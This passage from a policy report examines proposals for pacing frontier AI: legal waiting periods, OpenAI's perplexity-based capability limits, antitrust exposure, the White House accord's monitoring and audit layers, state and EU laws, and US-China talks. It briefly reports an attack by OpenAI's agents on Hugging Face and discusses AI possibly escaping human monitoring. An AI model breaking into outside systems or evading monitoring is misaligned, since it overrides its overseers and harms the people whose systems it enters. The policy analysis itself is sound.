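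Such a law would deal with most of the collective action problem among American companies, because none would lose customers to another by complying. It would not apply to Chinese developers.

### How much time the waiting period would gain

The waiting period is specific enough for forecasters to estimate its effect. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the group's modelling of three measures:

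| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14 days' wait, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The third measure, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, drew most of the headlines. Lifland's model suggests it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

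All these figures are medians of wide distributions. They are also based on the assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Under his version, a company could avoid the wait by training a series of models, each only a little better than the last. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed its waiting period.

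A law that binds only American companies can't gain more time than their lead over China, which averages about seven months. Lifland's estimates are within that limit.

Some safety researchers think the proposal would still let AI development move much too fast. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that nothing in it would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, object to the fifth principle. They argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so a regulator who judges models one by one may approve risky development.

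Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether safety has kept up with capability. But better methods let a company do more research with the same chips, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold progress at a given speed.

### OpenAI's limit on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. It argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman therefore want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards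 before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the model does.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other tests to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that typically gives a one-in-ten chance to the word that actually comes next has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI has begun to publish its own figures, although competitors could learn from them.

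Other companies' perplexity figures would be hard to compare with OpenAI's, because models process text in pieces and each company divides the text differently. Suppose two models both give a certain word a one-in-a-hundred chance. One processes the word whole, so its perplexity on that word is 100. The other splits it into two pieces and gives each a one-in-ten chance, so its perplexity per piece is 10, though it predicts the word no better. Companies would have to agree on the unit and the test text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that comparisons are difficult and that perplexity doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

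The proposal would help most in an assurance game, where companies would all like to stop at some point and could use a shared measure to settle where. OpenAI complains that it now makes safety decisions without knowing what standards other companies follow. But companies would also need a reason to stop there, as the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment had. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first threshold would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

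They also assign no specific role to governments, though OpenAI had proposed one in June. Its proposed federal law would have required developers to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, test models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the centre couldn't block a release, and that a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would therefore have had almost no effect.

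### Why an agreement between rivals may be illegal

If companies set the thresholds among themselves, they risk breaking competition (antitrust) law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", deciding whether the agreement does competition more harm than good. An agreement to slow down looks risky under either approach, because customers would get a better product later than they would under competition.

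A good motive may not protect an agreement to limit competition from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that nobody can justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The case for pacing AI comes close to the argument the Court rejected.

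Companies remain free to slow down individually, so the law allows unilateral restraint but threatens joint restraint.

On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay. They say the plan makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they trace it to the employees' statement in July.

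The plaintiffs don't deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says it "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down for safety, and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

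The case was still at an early stage at the end of November. SpaceXAI tried to leave it and take its dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig (2026), *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November a judge refused to let the company separate itself from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton (2026), *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies made an unlawful agreement, which the plaintiffs must prove to win. Showing that several executives liked the same essay would not be enough. Google's four Gemini 4 releases that autumn make it harder to argue that everyone slowed down.

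Even a weak antitrust case can discourage companies from cooperating, because plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If a court decided that an agreement had reduced the value of ten million subscriptions by $1 a month for a year, the companies would owe $360 million. A company reluctant to slow down could also use this risk as an excuse not to discuss it.

Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start giving one another confidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). He may be right about sharing security methods or agreeing on how to test models, which courts are more likely to accept, but an agreement to delay products is much harder to defend.

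Antitrust experts have mostly opposed a special exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them whether the law should protect such agreements. Some thought the existing rules were enough to distinguish real safety work from a cartel. The most common answer was that companies need no exemption but would benefit from official guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One contributor warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, didn't want agencies to weigh safety against competition at all. At least one would accept an exemption. The contributors are anonymous and the Chamber gives no exact count, so their answers are more useful as a guide to the arguments than as a poll.

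Guidance from the Justice Department wouldn't stop subscribers from suing, because a letter from the department only states what the department itself intends to do. A law that required every company to wait 60 days would avoid this problem, because a company that obeys a law isn't making an agreement with its rivals. Companies may lobby together for such a law, since the Supreme Court has long protected joint petitions to the government.

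### Trump's refusal and the charge of regulatory capture

Trump has shown no wish to sign such a law. After the September essay he wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Later that month, CBS News reported that he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that the Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

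Yet his administration already holds models back. In August, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". So there is little doubt that the government has power over American companies. But a company can't plan around criteria it doesn't know, or trust that they apply equally to its rivals.

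The administration's allies have also questioned Anthropic's motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar charge against Amodei's later proposals, comparing them to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design an approval process too expensive for any generic drug to pass.

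Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. His November principles likewise apply only to frontier companies. This is a good answer for small start-ups, but a weaker one for companies that publish open-weight models close to the frontier. They compete with Anthropic, and a safety test before release could be harder for them to pass, because nobody can recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded.

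Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down, Freedom Bunker reports. Amodei does ask for a well-defined procedure to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks disputed decisions are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. A regulator that can stop any frontier model could also favour companies that please the president, which is easier to imagine given the unspecified criteria of 2026.

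Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) accuses Anthropic of almost the opposite of what Sacks alleged. He says the company has lobbied for only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and prevented the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. Supporting it fits a company that wants few limits on itself better than one that wants strict rules to crush its competitors, though Bullock says Anthropic would probably argue that the bill was a mistake. Amodei now promises to make passing his principles one of his top priorities, and his critics could test that promise by asking him to support a strong bill.

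### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the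 statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls that keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter |
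| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The accord covers every leading American developer, including those that have shown less interest in slowing down. Anyone can see whether a company announces an auditor on time, but it is much harder to know whether the auditor is any good. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. The auditors also report to the company's own board, so a rival may learn very little from their work. The accord would give the companies more confidence in one another if they published the results or all used the same auditor.

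The accord does even less to limit the pace of AI development. A company could pass every audit while advancing as fast as it liked, and it would not be fined for failing one. The accord mainly addresses accidents that companies already have strong reasons to prevent, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

### Laws that can punish

A few governments have gone further and passed binding laws. The strongest is the EU's AI Act. Its rules for general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies.

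In the United States, ARI counted three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect that January, New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has SB 315. Such laws require a large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the developer can be penalised if it breaks its own plan. The main provisions of the best-known laws compare with the accord as follows:

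| Rule | Main duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
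| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum California fine equals about ten minutes of revenue. The maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The state fines are far too small to outweigh the gain from breaking the rules if that gain is leadership in AI. The state laws are more likely to work through publicity, lawsuits and employees who report violations.

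These laws still give rivals some assurance. Once a company has published a framework, its competitors know what it has promised, and a state official can sue if it breaks that promise. But the threat of enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less, and none of the state laws requires a developer to pause when others don't.

The AI Act could, in principle, keep a dangerous model off the European market no matter who built it. It is less able to control what happens before a product launch. If an American company uses an unreleased model to build the next one, European officials have little power over this. Amodei's waiting period targets that activity, so his principles would add to existing law mostly by covering companies' internal research.

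### Beijing's answer

Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese state media criticized the September essay's call to slow down as a reaction to Chinese competition, and that *China Daily* compared the plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The complaint has some basis, because Amodei again combined coordination with "holding the line on export controls" in his November essay, and he supports three bills aimed at restraining China's AI development.

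LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* distinguishes throttling Chinese AI development from making a deal with China, and suggests trading the first for the second. The Montreal Protocol worked roughly this way, because a country could escape its trade restrictions by joining. The chip controls currently apply to China whether or not it slows down, so they give it no reason to. They could become an incentive if Washington offered to relax some of them in return for verified limits on frontier training. China could keep the chips and break the agreement, so inspection would have to come first.

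The two governments have at least begun to talk. Reuters reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Neither the reporting channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may build.

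Talks can still change what each side believes about the other. In the earlier example, the United States raced because it saw a 40% chance that China's leaders considered the danger trivial. If talks convinced American officials that the chance was only 20%, holding back could become the better choice. The incident channel might help, since a government that reports its own accidents shows that it takes them seriously.

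The AI Futures Project wants governments to act much sooner. Lifland thinks that the world needs many years, not one or two, to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and that no American lead could last that long. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume their research, but as slowly as they could without losing. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a partly similar bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules.

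Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Much of the disagreement over a pause comes from different views of how much time safety requires. If a few extra months are enough, a law for American companies could provide them. If it takes ten years, China has to take part, and leaving this until last loses time the two countries could spend negotiating.

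An early American pause would put the negotiators under great pressure, because Chinese developers would catch up in about seven months at their usual speed. The first strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union took two and a half years, from 1969 to 1972, even though each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Lifland's plan allows for a failed negotiation, but Chinese leaders could read it too and delay their answer to see how much of the American lead disappeared.
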